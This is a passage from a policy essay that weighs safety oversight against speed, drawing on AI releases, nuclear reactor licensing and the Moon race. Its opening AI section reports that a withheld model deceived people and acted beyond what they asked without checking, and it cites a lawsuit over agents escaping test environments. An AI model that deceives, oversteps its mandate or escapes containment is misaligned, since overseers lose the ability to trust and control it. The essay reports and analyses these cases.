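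A safety check can lead a company to drop a planned release, not just delay it by a month. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

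OpenAI lost a product it had already paid to train. It lost less time, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers waited between a few weeks and two months after the planned launch for a better model. In a November publication that EconoTimes summarised, the company acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence of safety slows its releases.

This is a trade-off between safety and speed, but OpenAI applied its own standards, so a government that wanted the model on the market sooner would have had no rule to repeal. An earlier release may not have helped the company either, because businesses have little use for an agent that deceives them and another accident could have been expensive. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments.

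How much an AI company loses by being cautious also depends on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a game theory term for a situation in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Two AI companies might both prefer a slower pace, but each fears losing customers to the other if it slows down first. Anthropic paused some of its training too, and Fortune (2026) described both companies as trying to show concern for safety without slowing so much that they lose customers to a more capable rival.

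OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposed shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company believes its own pause hurt its competitive position and argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. A law that binds every American developer largely removes this problem within the United States, because none of them falls behind another by obeying. The disadvantage relative to developers abroad remains. A safety measure may therefore badly hurt a company's competitive position when it acts alone, but have little effect on the national lead if everyone has to adopt it.

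### Can rules speed up innovation?

Some people deny that oversight slows an industry. In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate, and that the gains can offset part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. Abiri applies this argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, to AI. The hypothesis has a weaker version, that rules cause some innovation, and a stronger one, that the innovation is worth more than the rules cost. Only the stronger version would mean that oversight makes a developer faster.

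The evidence from environmental policy mostly supports the weaker claim. Abiri credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with setting off the electric car revolution, including the rise of Tesla. He also reads a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb as showing that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. But another review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that rules can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies. Rules tend to produce more of what they require, so by analogy AI safety rules should produce better tests and monitors, which may or may not make models more capable.

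Abiri's examples from finance and medicine concern the design of regulation. Britain's financial regulator lets companies try out new products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut authorisation time by 40 per cent compared with its normal procedure. This doesn't show that the companies moved faster than they would have without any procedure. Abiri also reports that companies which completed the sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but a more careful study found a 15 per cent increase in funding. The regulator probably admitted companies that were already promising, which would explain much of the larger figure.

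The US drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in the decade after 2012. Congress had set deadlines and let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. A government can likewise save time on AI testing, without dropping the test, by hiring enough testers and giving them a deadline.

Training from human feedback is a good example of AI safety work that paid for itself. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into useful products. No law required it, so the example supports only part of the Porter hypothesis, but it shows that safety and capability can improve together.

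Alexander reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules slow the United States or speed it up relative to China. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which could make Chinese espionage harder. Tracking where chips are would help stop smuggling. Small rules now may also prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident.

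The last point lends itself to a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an accident so serious that the government halts AI training for a year, and safety rules halve that chance. They then save an average of

0.025 × 365 = nine days,

more than the three to six days that they cost on Alexander's figures. The 5 per cent is invented, and at 2 per cent the rules would save less than four days. When the costs are this small, a modest change in the risk of an accident decides whether the rules slow a country down.

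### Where the costs are larger

The burden is heavier for small companies and for organisations that use AI. Compliance often has a fixed cost, and a million dollars a year is 0.004 per cent of a $25 billion training run but a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million. Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to weak capital markets and to its bankruptcy, immigration and labour rules. She accepts, however, that digital regulation imposes real costs on smaller firms.

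California avoids much of this problem by reserving the main duties of SB 53 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Colorado's AI Act, by contrast, required yearly assessments for discrimination and made schools, hospitals and employers tell people about decisions made with AI and let them appeal. Astral Codex Ten argues that under such rules some organisations would give up on AI, and some markets would go to whichever large company had the best lawyers. Estimates of training costs don't include these losses, which matter most if the contest with China is about applying AI.

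Campaigners who win a disclosure law may go on to ask for audits, then for licences. If a developer needed a licence to train each new generation of models and had to stop its research for six months while officials decided, it would forgo growth by a factor of 3.2 at METR's doubling time. Over a one-year pause, it would forgo growth by a factor of ten. If America paused for a year and China did not, America would lose between half and all of the lead that Alexander estimates. For this reason, most people who advocate a pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI asks for an international treaty that China would also sign, with enough enforcement to make it hold.

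At that level, rules on AI would cause as long a delay as a late power connection. But the United States has neither a licensing system for training nor a mandatory pause, so it cannot save that time by loosening its current rules. Opponents of today's lighter laws may be trying to prevent heavier ones. Alexander concedes that the worry could become reasonable, perhaps in the 2030s, if China has solved its chip shortage by then and safety rules have become much stricter.

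## The nuclear race and reactor licensing

Countries have raced one another to build nuclear weapons and then nuclear power stations, and their records show what happened to safety. The questions for each episode are whether the race weakened oversight and whether weaker oversight saved any time. Most recently, the Trump administration has been loosening reactor rules, partly to supply power for AI.

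### Windscale and Mayak

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress barred Americans from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries. Britain then hurried to make its own bomb. At Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, the government built two reactors to turn uranium into plutonium. The first started in October 1950, and Britain had plutonium for a bomb by March 1952, according to La Radioactivité's *windscale accident*.

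To save time, the engineers cooled the piles with ordinary air. Fans blew it through the graphite that held the fuel and out of tall chimneys, at about two tons a second according to Nuclear Engineering International. A sealed system that circulated gas under pressure would have taken longer to develop. If the fuel caught fire, the air would feed the flames and carry radioactive material over the countryside. The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on filters, which colleagues called Cockcroft's Folly. The chimneys were already going up, so the builders had to put the filters at the top.

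Lorna Arnold, the official historian of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, describes further shortcuts in her book *Windscale 1957*. In 1950 managers found that the metal cans around the fuel absorbed too many neutrons. Lowry (2017), quoting Arnold, explains that there was no time to send the cans back to the factory, so staff trimmed about a million cooling fins on site in three weeks. The trimming did not cause the fire seven years later, but the pressure for output continued. In the mid-1950s ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop them, so the piles had to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in such bombs, as well as plutonium. Managers loaded materials that the piles were not designed to hold and waited longer between the heat treatments that kept the graphite safe.

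Neutrons knock the graphite's carbon atoms out of place, which stores energy. If too much builds up, the graphite can suddenly heat itself. Operators therefore shut a pile down from time to time and warmed it to release the energy gradually. The designers had not planned for this procedure, so the thermometers were not where the graphite became hottest.

On 7 October 1957 the operators began to treat Pile 1. The next day their readings suggested that the process was dying out, and they heated the pile again. Some of the fuel overheated and caught fire without their noticing. On 10 October workers looked inside the pile and saw a red glow. They put the fire out the following day by pumping in water, at the risk of an explosion, and shutting off the air. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, but iodine escaped and settled on pastures, and officials banned milk from about 500 square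 kilometres of farmland. The encyclopedia article *Windscale fire* cites an estimate of 100 eventual cancer deaths and later population studies that suggest fewer.

An official inquiry mainly blamed the second heating. Arnold points to earlier causes, describing a small, overstretched staff who had to meet military targets with reactors that nobody fully understood. On her account the race contributed to the fire, though nobody repealed a safety rule. The Atomic Energy Authority both ran the piles and judged whether they were safe, so there was no outside oversight to weaken. The fire helped to create outside oversight of civil reactors. In 1959 Parliament required them to have a licence, and a new inspectorate enforced the law.

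Hurrying did save Britain time. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the fire, and in 1958 the United States agreed to resume sharing nuclear secrets with it. But Britain's losses from hurrying included the two piles, which never made plutonium again.

Eleven days before the Windscale fire, a much worse accident happened at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals. The cooling system of a tank of radioactive waste had failed, and nobody had repaired it. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. Wind carried the fallout some 300 kilometres. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 people out of their villages, many without explanation. On the seven-point international scale for nuclear accidents, the Mayak explosion ranks at level 6 and the Windscale fire at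 level 5.

Mayak's managers had already taken greater risks than their British counterparts. In the first years of production, they poured waste directly into the Techa, a river that villagers drank from. Their hurry also achieved its aim, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, years earlier than many American experts expected.

The two accidents suggest that democracy gave people limited protection. British farmers heard about the danger within days, whereas the Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989. But in a weapons race even a democracy can hide the evidence voters need to demand better oversight. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report on Windscale, partly because he feared that the US Congress would refuse to work with a careless partner. The public could not read it until 1988.

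### Promoter and regulator

Civil nuclear power in the United States also began with a race. Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that projections in the early 1950s showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity. Officials mostly feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. In 1953, Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would side with the Soviet Union if it won.

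In 1954 Congress gave the AEC three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its dangers. Willard Libby, another commissioner, said a year later that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC's officials cared about safety, partly because they knew an accident could set the industry back for years, but they also had to show progress. In 1956 two Democrats in Congress who thought America was falling behind proposed that the government itself build six reactors of different designs. The bill narrowly failed, and the AEC came under still more pressure to prove that private companies could build reactors.

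The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. To get a construction permit, a company had to give only "reasonable assurance" that its reactor could run at the chosen site without undue risk. After the company built the reactor, the AEC checked the plant and decided whether to let it operate. Construction could therefore begin before all safety questions were resolved. According to Walker and Wellock, AEC officials knew this approach was debatable but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

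### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of Detroit. It was to be a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, cooled by liquid sodium. Two months earlier a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test.

The AEC sent the application to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. In June the committee reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It wanted more experiments first. The AEC kept this report from the public, and in August it granted the permit, with one commissioner, Murray, voting against. The permit required the company to answer the open questions before operating the reactor.

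This was a clear case of a regulator setting aside its own experts' doubts while competing with foreign rivals. But the rivalry was not the only cause, because the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, also wanted to show that private industry could build reactors itself.

The decision soon led to more oversight. Murray had told Congress about the committee's doubts, and Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee overseeing the AEC, was furious that the report was secret. In 1957 Congress made the panel of experts permanent, ordered the AEC to publish its reports on reactor applications, and required public hearings before a permit. Trade unions challenged the Fermi permit and won in a federal appeals court in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two in 1961. The majority held that the AEC could wait to make its final safety finding until the company asked to operate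 the reactor, and that the company built at its own risk. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called this a "light-hearted approach" to a deadly technology. He doubted that the AEC would refuse to let a company operate a reactor it had spent a fortune building.

The reactor first ran in August 1963. On 5 October 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, causing fuel in two assemblies to melt. Operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and very little radioactivity escaped from the plant. By most accounts the company had added the zirconium late in construction to satisfy the safety experts, so extra caution may have contributed to the accident too. Repairs took until 1970. Two years later the AEC refused to extend the licence, and the reactor closed after producing very little electricity.

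The early permit probably let the reactor start running sooner, because the company could build it while researchers worked on the safety questions. But it did not help the United States in the race. American companies came to dominate the reactor market with a different type, cooled by ordinary water, which engineers had first developed for navy submarines. France built its large programme on an American design of this type. The outcome of the race would almost certainly have been the same if the AEC had made the Fermi company wait for the experiments.

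### Why Congress split the agency

Walker and Wellock's account of these early years draws on *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the detailed history by George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's duties were incompatible within one agency. The AEC put weapons and promotion first, which gradually destroyed public confidence in its safety work. All three historians wrote for the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory duties, so they may have been more inclined than others to see splitting the AEC as necessary.

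The clearest example came in 1972 and 1973, at long public hearings on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor if it loses its water. Some of the AEC's own specialists testified that they doubted the systems would work and that managers had discouraged them from saying so. By then the AEC was also fighting over radiation limits and the environmental effects of new plants.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress made oversight more independent in the hope of gaining both safety and speed. The 1973 oil embargo had made the need for energy urgent, and President Nixon wanted an agency that could license reactors faster by concentrating on that task.

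### Licensing reactors for AI

Fifty years later, American technology companies want nuclear power for their data centres. Microsoft, for example, has agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania if its owner restarts it. The reactor next to it partly melted down in 1979.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. The most important for safety, Executive Order 14300, gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide on an application to build or operate a new reactor. It also requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations, reconsider its radiation limits and reduce the role of the safety committee. The order lists AI among the industries that need the electricity, and in it Trump criticizes the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard for the "geopolitical costs". The government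 loosened safety rules with both AI and foreign rivals in mind, but these were construction rules, and the order contains nothing about testing AI models.

According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had created the NRC to separate regulating nuclear power from encouraging it.

In autumn 2026 the NRC completed several changes:

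- **Hearings.** Opponents can challenge an application before a panel of judges, a process that often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). It saves time mainly by holding the hearing while its staff are still reviewing the design. The standards for getting a licence stay the same.
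- **Test data.** A company can use results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has approved, but it must identify any differences in design or site that affect safety, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains.
- **The safety committee.** The panel that doubted the Fermi reactor will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other important safety questions. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supports it.

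Under the third rule the committee would still review a reactor like Fermi, because it was the first of its kind. The rule matters more for later copies, where experts might find a problem that the first review missed. The NRC has also proposed a much larger revision, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

Some companies can avoid the NRC at first. Federal law lets the Department of Energy approve reactors for research and testing, and one of Trump's orders told it to get at least three running by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. The department chose 11 projects for the pilot programme, and four reached criticality (a sustained chain reaction) in time. The fourth belonged to Aalo Atomics, a Texas company that designs reactors for AI data centres. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*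 (2026) reports that Aalo had broken ground less than eight months earlier.

The Department of Energy (2026) calls the programme "a shining example of how regulatory reform can accelerate innovation". The speed is impressive, but Aalo's test ran at zero power, so the reactor made almost no heat. Such a test confirms that the fuel and controls behave as expected, but it gives little evidence of how the reactor copes with months of high temperatures, which caused trouble for many earlier designs. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) call the next stage "the hard part" in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*. Aalo plans to power a data centre at its test site in 2027.

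The Energy Department also rewrote the safety rules for the pilot. NPR reported in January 2026 that officials had cut more than 750 pages from the department's internal orders and shared the new versions with the companies before the public could see them. They loosened requirements on security, groundwater and record-keeping, and dropped the long-standing principle that operators should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when doses are already under the legal limit. The department replied that it was removing unnecessary burdens without making reactors less safe. As in the AEC's time, an agency whose job is to promote nuclear power was deciding whether reactors were safe, and it faced a deadline set by the president.

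Three larger projects received construction permits from the NRC in 2026:

| Project | Capacity | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 345 megawatts | has a permit; needs an operating licence |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, Clinch River | 300 megawatts | has a permit; no date for construction |
| Dow and X-energy, Texas | 320 megawatts | has a permit; Dow has not decided whether to build |

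The NRC reviewed the Clinch River application in 14 months, four fewer than planned, but the project's owner is still negotiating over who will pay for it, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The NRC issued the Texas permit on an 18-month schedule. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and, if it goes ahead, to start the plant in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Both projects now depend more on money than on the permit, so the time saved in review may not help either plant open sooner.

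Trump's order was only part of the reason for the quick reviews. X-energy's chief executive gave some of the credit to reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years. The most recent, the ADVANCE Act of 2024, passed with large majorities from both parties, and President Biden signed it.

The three plants would have a combined capacity of 965 megawatts. Running 90 per cent of the time, they would produce

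965 MW × 0.9 = about 870 megawatts on average,

roughly as much as the solar panels that China installed in a single week of 2025. Faster licensing could matter a great deal if companies go on to build dozens of copies, but these first plants will do little to close the gap in power supply.

### Were the old rules too slow?

Supporters of the changes have a good case that the NRC was slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and prepared some two million pages of documents to get its first design certified. The process took from 2017 to 2023. The NRC charged companies by the hour for its reviews, and its detailed rules for large water-cooled reactors made little sense for other types. For decades, few new designs reached the market.

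Delay also costs lives, because people burn fossil fuels instead. The economists Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European gas plants caused about 2.8 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear plants fewer than 0.1. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time generates 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces gas, it therefore prevents about

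7.9 × 2.8 = 22 deaths a year.

A regulator that delays such a reactor for three years to remove a very small accident risk may do more harm than good. American gas plants may cause fewer deaths than this, but coal plants cause many more.

A related dispute concerns low doses of radiation. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small. Trump's order calls for reconsidering this assumption, and some evidence from Windscale favours its critics. Devanney describes a study by McNally and colleagues of people in Cumbria, the county around Windscale, who were under 20 at the time of the fire. They had slightly more thyroid cancer than people elsewhere in England, but so did Cumbrians born after the fire, and none of the differences was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for clusters of cases.

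But such a study could easily miss a small effect. A much larger one, published in the *BMJ* in 2023, followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, and found that deaths from cancer rose with the dose even when workers received it slowly. The old assumption is still a reasonable basis for protecting people, but that doesn't mean every measure to reduce a tiny dose is worth its cost.

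Critics of the changes reply that licensing rarely stopped reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two received their licences in 2012 and opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. A faster licence would not have fixed the incomplete designs, faulty components and inexperienced builders that caused much of the delay. NuScale cancelled its first plant in 2023, after the NRC had certified its design, because costs had risen and too few utilities wanted the power.

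Both sides can be partly right. Strict rules can raise the cost of construction as well as delay the licence, for example when a regulator orders changes to a half-built plant. A 2020 study of American plants by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, published in *Joule*, found that safety requirements were an important cause of rising costs and that falling productivity on building sites was another.

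The critics' more serious worry is about the NRC's independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC, without giving a cause. The following month Politico reported that an administration representative had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy Department or the military had already tested. The test-data rule the NRC adopted in October 2026 is stricter than this, because NRC staff must still evaluate each commercial plant themselves. It is harder to judge from outside whether they feel free to reject one.

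Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. Japan then shut down all its reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and most have never restarted. The country lost far more time and power through the shutdown than lenient regulation could have saved.

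### What carries over to AI

The changes of 2025 and 2026 show that a democracy short of electricity may loosen safety rules to build faster. They are weaker evidence that it will loosen AI oversight, because testing an AI model, unlike licensing a reactor, cannot delay a power station.

However, AI oversight could repeat the AEC's mistake of combining promotion with regulation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the federal government, is part of the Department of Commerce, whose main job is to help American business. The center cannot refuse a licence, as the AEC could, but its staff could face the same pressure to find a model safe when their superiors want it on the market.

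Justice Douglas's worry about the Fermi reactor also applies to tests done just before a model's release. By then the developer has spent heavily on training, and a regulator may hesitate to make the developer discard the model. The pressure can be resisted, since OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after training it. Checks during training would still reduce the pressure, because the developer would have less to lose by changing course.

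The accidents at Windscale, Fermi and Fukushima all led to long shutdowns, and an AI accident could likewise cause a longer delay than the tests that might have prevented it. The comparison is limited, though, because a damaged reactor stays in place and engineers can study it for years, while a dangerous model can spread as soon as someone steals or publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work. Nuclear regulators could also rely on well-understood physics and on instruments that measure radiation precisely, whereas researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

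Regulators also have much less time with AI. The AEC approved the Fermi reactor with safety questions unanswered, but it then had seven years to look for answers before the reactor ran. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months may replace each one before anyone has answered the questions about it.

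## The Moon race and the supersonic airliner

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet government secretly set itself the same goal three years later. Both countries hurried, and in the first four months of 1967 both lost men in spacecraft that were not ready. Hurrying weakened safety checks in both countries but saved little time, and it probably delayed the Soviet program by years. The United States was also competing to build a supersonic airliner in those years, but it gave up in 1971 and lost little by doing so.

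### The Apollo 1 fire

On the evening of 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch planned for the following month. They lay in a sealed Apollo capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida. A fire swept through the cabin in seconds, and all three died from breathing toxic gases.

NASA, the American space agency, appointed a review board the same day. In NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, named after the rocket's number, the board concluded that an electrical arc near the floor had probably started the fire, though it never proved this. It was more certain about why the fire spread so fast. The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch. Ordinary air at sea level has a pressure of 14.7, and about 21 per cent of it is oxygen, so the astronauts were surrounded by

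16.7 ÷ (14.7 × 0.21) = 5.4 times

as much oxygen as there is in the same volume of air. Many materials that barely smoulder in air burn fiercely in such an atmosphere, and the cabin was full of them, including nylon netting and Velcro.

The crew could not get out because the inner hatch opened inward and the pressure of the hot gas held it shut. Even in normal conditions the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and the cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to remove the hatches.

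NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but rejected it for fear that it might open by accident in space, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). NASA was weighing one danger against another. The race had little to do with that decision or with the use of pure oxygen, which had worked well on the earlier Mercury and Gemini flights. The senators thought those successes had made NASA complacent.

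NASA had special precautions for hazardous tests, but nobody had classed this test as hazardous. No fire or medical teams stood by, and the crew had no procedure for escaping a fire inside the capsule. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, records that the site's safety office saw this as the inquiry's key finding.

The paperwork shows clearer signs of haste. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the capsule without having carried out 113 significant engineering orders, and another 623 followed after delivery. Officials issued 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the test and four more the next morning. Managers agreed orally to go ahead without completing and signing the required list of conditions. The board found that the late revisions did not contribute to the accident, but they left the staff too little time to learn the procedure.

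The best evidence that the schedule mattered came from NASA's administrator, James Webb, who told the committee in November 1967 that some improvements in the new capsule rested on knowledge NASA already had before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of flammable material. The race gave NASA a reason to put off a change that would have made a fire much less deadly, though it did not cause the fire by itself.

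Congress had also been overseeing the programme with too little information. In late 1965 a team under General Samuel Phillips had reported serious faults in North American's management, but NASA did not tell the senators. NASA testified that those faults had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy still worried that, without the disaster, important shortcomings "might never have come to light". Senator Walter Mondale accused officials of trying to mislead the committee about the report.

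### The pause and the deadline

NASA redesigned the capsule. It strictly limited flammable material, which the Senate committee considered the most important improvement, and fitted a hatch that opened outward within seconds. It later filled the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. It also set up an Office of Flight Safety, independent of the managers who ran the flights, and Congress required NASA to appoint a safety advisory panel.

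The next flight with a crew, Apollo 7, took place in October 1968, about 20 months after the fire. In May 1967 NASA estimated that the whole programme would cost $23.19 billion, $472 million (2 per cent) more than it had estimated a year earlier, mostly because the schedule had stretched. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, more than five months before Kennedy's deadline.

The pause delayed the landing by much less than 20 months, because only crewed flights had stopped. NASA first launched its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, in November 1967, and tested the lunar module in orbit without a crew in January 1968. The lunar module was late for reasons unrelated to the fire, and no crew flew one until March 1969. By then the redesigned capsule had carried astronauts around the Moon, so the fire was no longer delaying the landing.

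NASA could also move quickly because it was already developing an improved capsule when the fire happened. It had to make that capsule safer anyway, so putting off the work had gained it almost nothing.

Few people in early 1968 could be sure of this outcome. The committee expected the accident to lower the chance of a landing before 1970. It defended the target date as useful for managing a huge project, but wanted safety to come first "even at the expense of target dates". Brooke and Percy added that a landing in the 1970s would not be a political or technical disaster. These elected politicians told the agency that it could be late, even during a race with a dictatorship.

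### Soyuz 1

In March 1967 General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of training Soviet cosmonauts, told Warsaw Radio that the Americans had died because of unnecessary haste and that his own country was in no such hurry. The cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died less than seven weeks later.

Soviet engineers had tested the new Soyuz spacecraft three times without a crew, and all three tests had gone badly. The first craft failed to orient itself properly for re-entry and was lost. The rocket carrying the second exploded and wrecked the launch pad. Recovery teams found the third at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield. The managers still planned to launch two Soyuz craft with cosmonauts on board, dock them and have two men cross from one to the other in spacesuits, although the obvious next step was a fourth test without a crew.

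In *Fifty years later*, published in The Space Review, the historian Asif Siddiqi gives three reasons for this decision. Soviet leaders wanted a success in time for that year's anniversaries, including the 50th anniversary of the Revolution. They also wanted to overtake the United States, which had flown ten Gemini missions while no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years. And managers discouraged dissent. The chief designer, Vasily Mishin, consulted engineers, and most of them recommended a flight with a crew, although a department chief, Ivan Prudnikov, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing.

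Nine days before the launch, the technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he was "not fully confident" of success but did not have strong enough grounds to object. Soyuz 1 lifted off on 23 April. One of its two solar panels failed to open, which left it short of power, and its orientation sensors stopped working. Mission control cancelled the second launch and brought Komarov down early. His parachutes failed, and the capsule hit the ground at high speed.

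Mishin later complained of constant pressure from officials but denied that it had led his staff into error. He said no supervisor would have approved a flight without being certain of his own system. That may be true, but certainty about each system doesn't justify confidence in the whole spacecraft. Another uncrewed test would have given the engineers a chance to find the parachute fault without killing anyone.

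The shortcut saved no time. No cosmonaut flew in a Soyuz for another 18 months, and the docking and transfer that managers had planned for April 1967 did not take place until January 1969.

### Two Moon rockets

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, was about as large as the Saturn V, but its builders tested it very differently.

| | Saturn V | N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to land on the Moon | May 1961 | August 1964 |
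| Engines in the first stage | 5 | 30 |
| Ground firing of the whole first stage | before every flight | never |
| First launch | November 1967, successful | February 1969, failed after 69 seconds |
| All launches | 13, none of which destroyed the rocket | 4, all failures |

The number of engines made testing more important. Suppose each engine has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a launch, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

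1 − 0.99⁵ = 5 per cent with five engines, and
1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26 per cent with thirty.

The N1's designers expected some engines to fail, so they gave the rocket a control system that could shut down a faulty engine and the one opposite it and keep flying on the rest. This works only if engines fail independently, but vibration, fires and pressure surges spread problems from one engine to others. Engineers can find these effects only by running the engines together.

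The Soviets had no stand that could hold the first stage while all thirty engines fired. Schedule pressure discouraged them from building one, according to Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025). daviddarling.info's *N-1* calls the first launch "a huge gamble" in a desperate bid to reach the Moon first. Some of the engines' valves worked only once, so engineers test-fired a few engines from each batch and installed the others untested.

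In the first launch, a fire broke out at the base of the rocket and the control system shut down every engine. In the second, on 3 July 1969, an engine exploded almost at once and the rocket fell back onto its launch pad. In the third, in June 1971, the rocket rolled out of control. In the fourth, in November 1972, a planned shutdown of the six central engines caused a pressure surge that burst fuel lines. A full firing on the ground could have exposed the faults behind the first, second and fourth failures. The roll came from exhaust and air flowing around the rocket in flight, which no test stand would have reproduced.

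Almost two years passed between the second and third launches of the Soviet N1 Moon rocket, partly because the explosion at the second had destroyed the pad. The government cancelled the lunar programme in May 1974, when a fifth N1 with better engines was nearly complete, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

NASA found many of its failures on the ground. Early versions of the Saturn V's F-1 engine sometimes tore themselves apart because the flame began to pulse. Engineers set off small bombs in running engines to see whether the flame would settle, and changed the design until it did. The work took about 2,000 full-scale tests. In April 1965 they fired a complete first stage for the first time, more than two years before one flew. A test version of the second stage burst on its stand in 1966.

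In *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA, Siddiqi writes that these differences led Soviet officials to misjudge NASA. They saw flight failures as a normal part of testing, and in early 1968 many of them doubted that NASA could fly enough successful missions in a row to land by the end of 1969. They had not taken into account how thoroughly NASA had tested Apollo on the ground.

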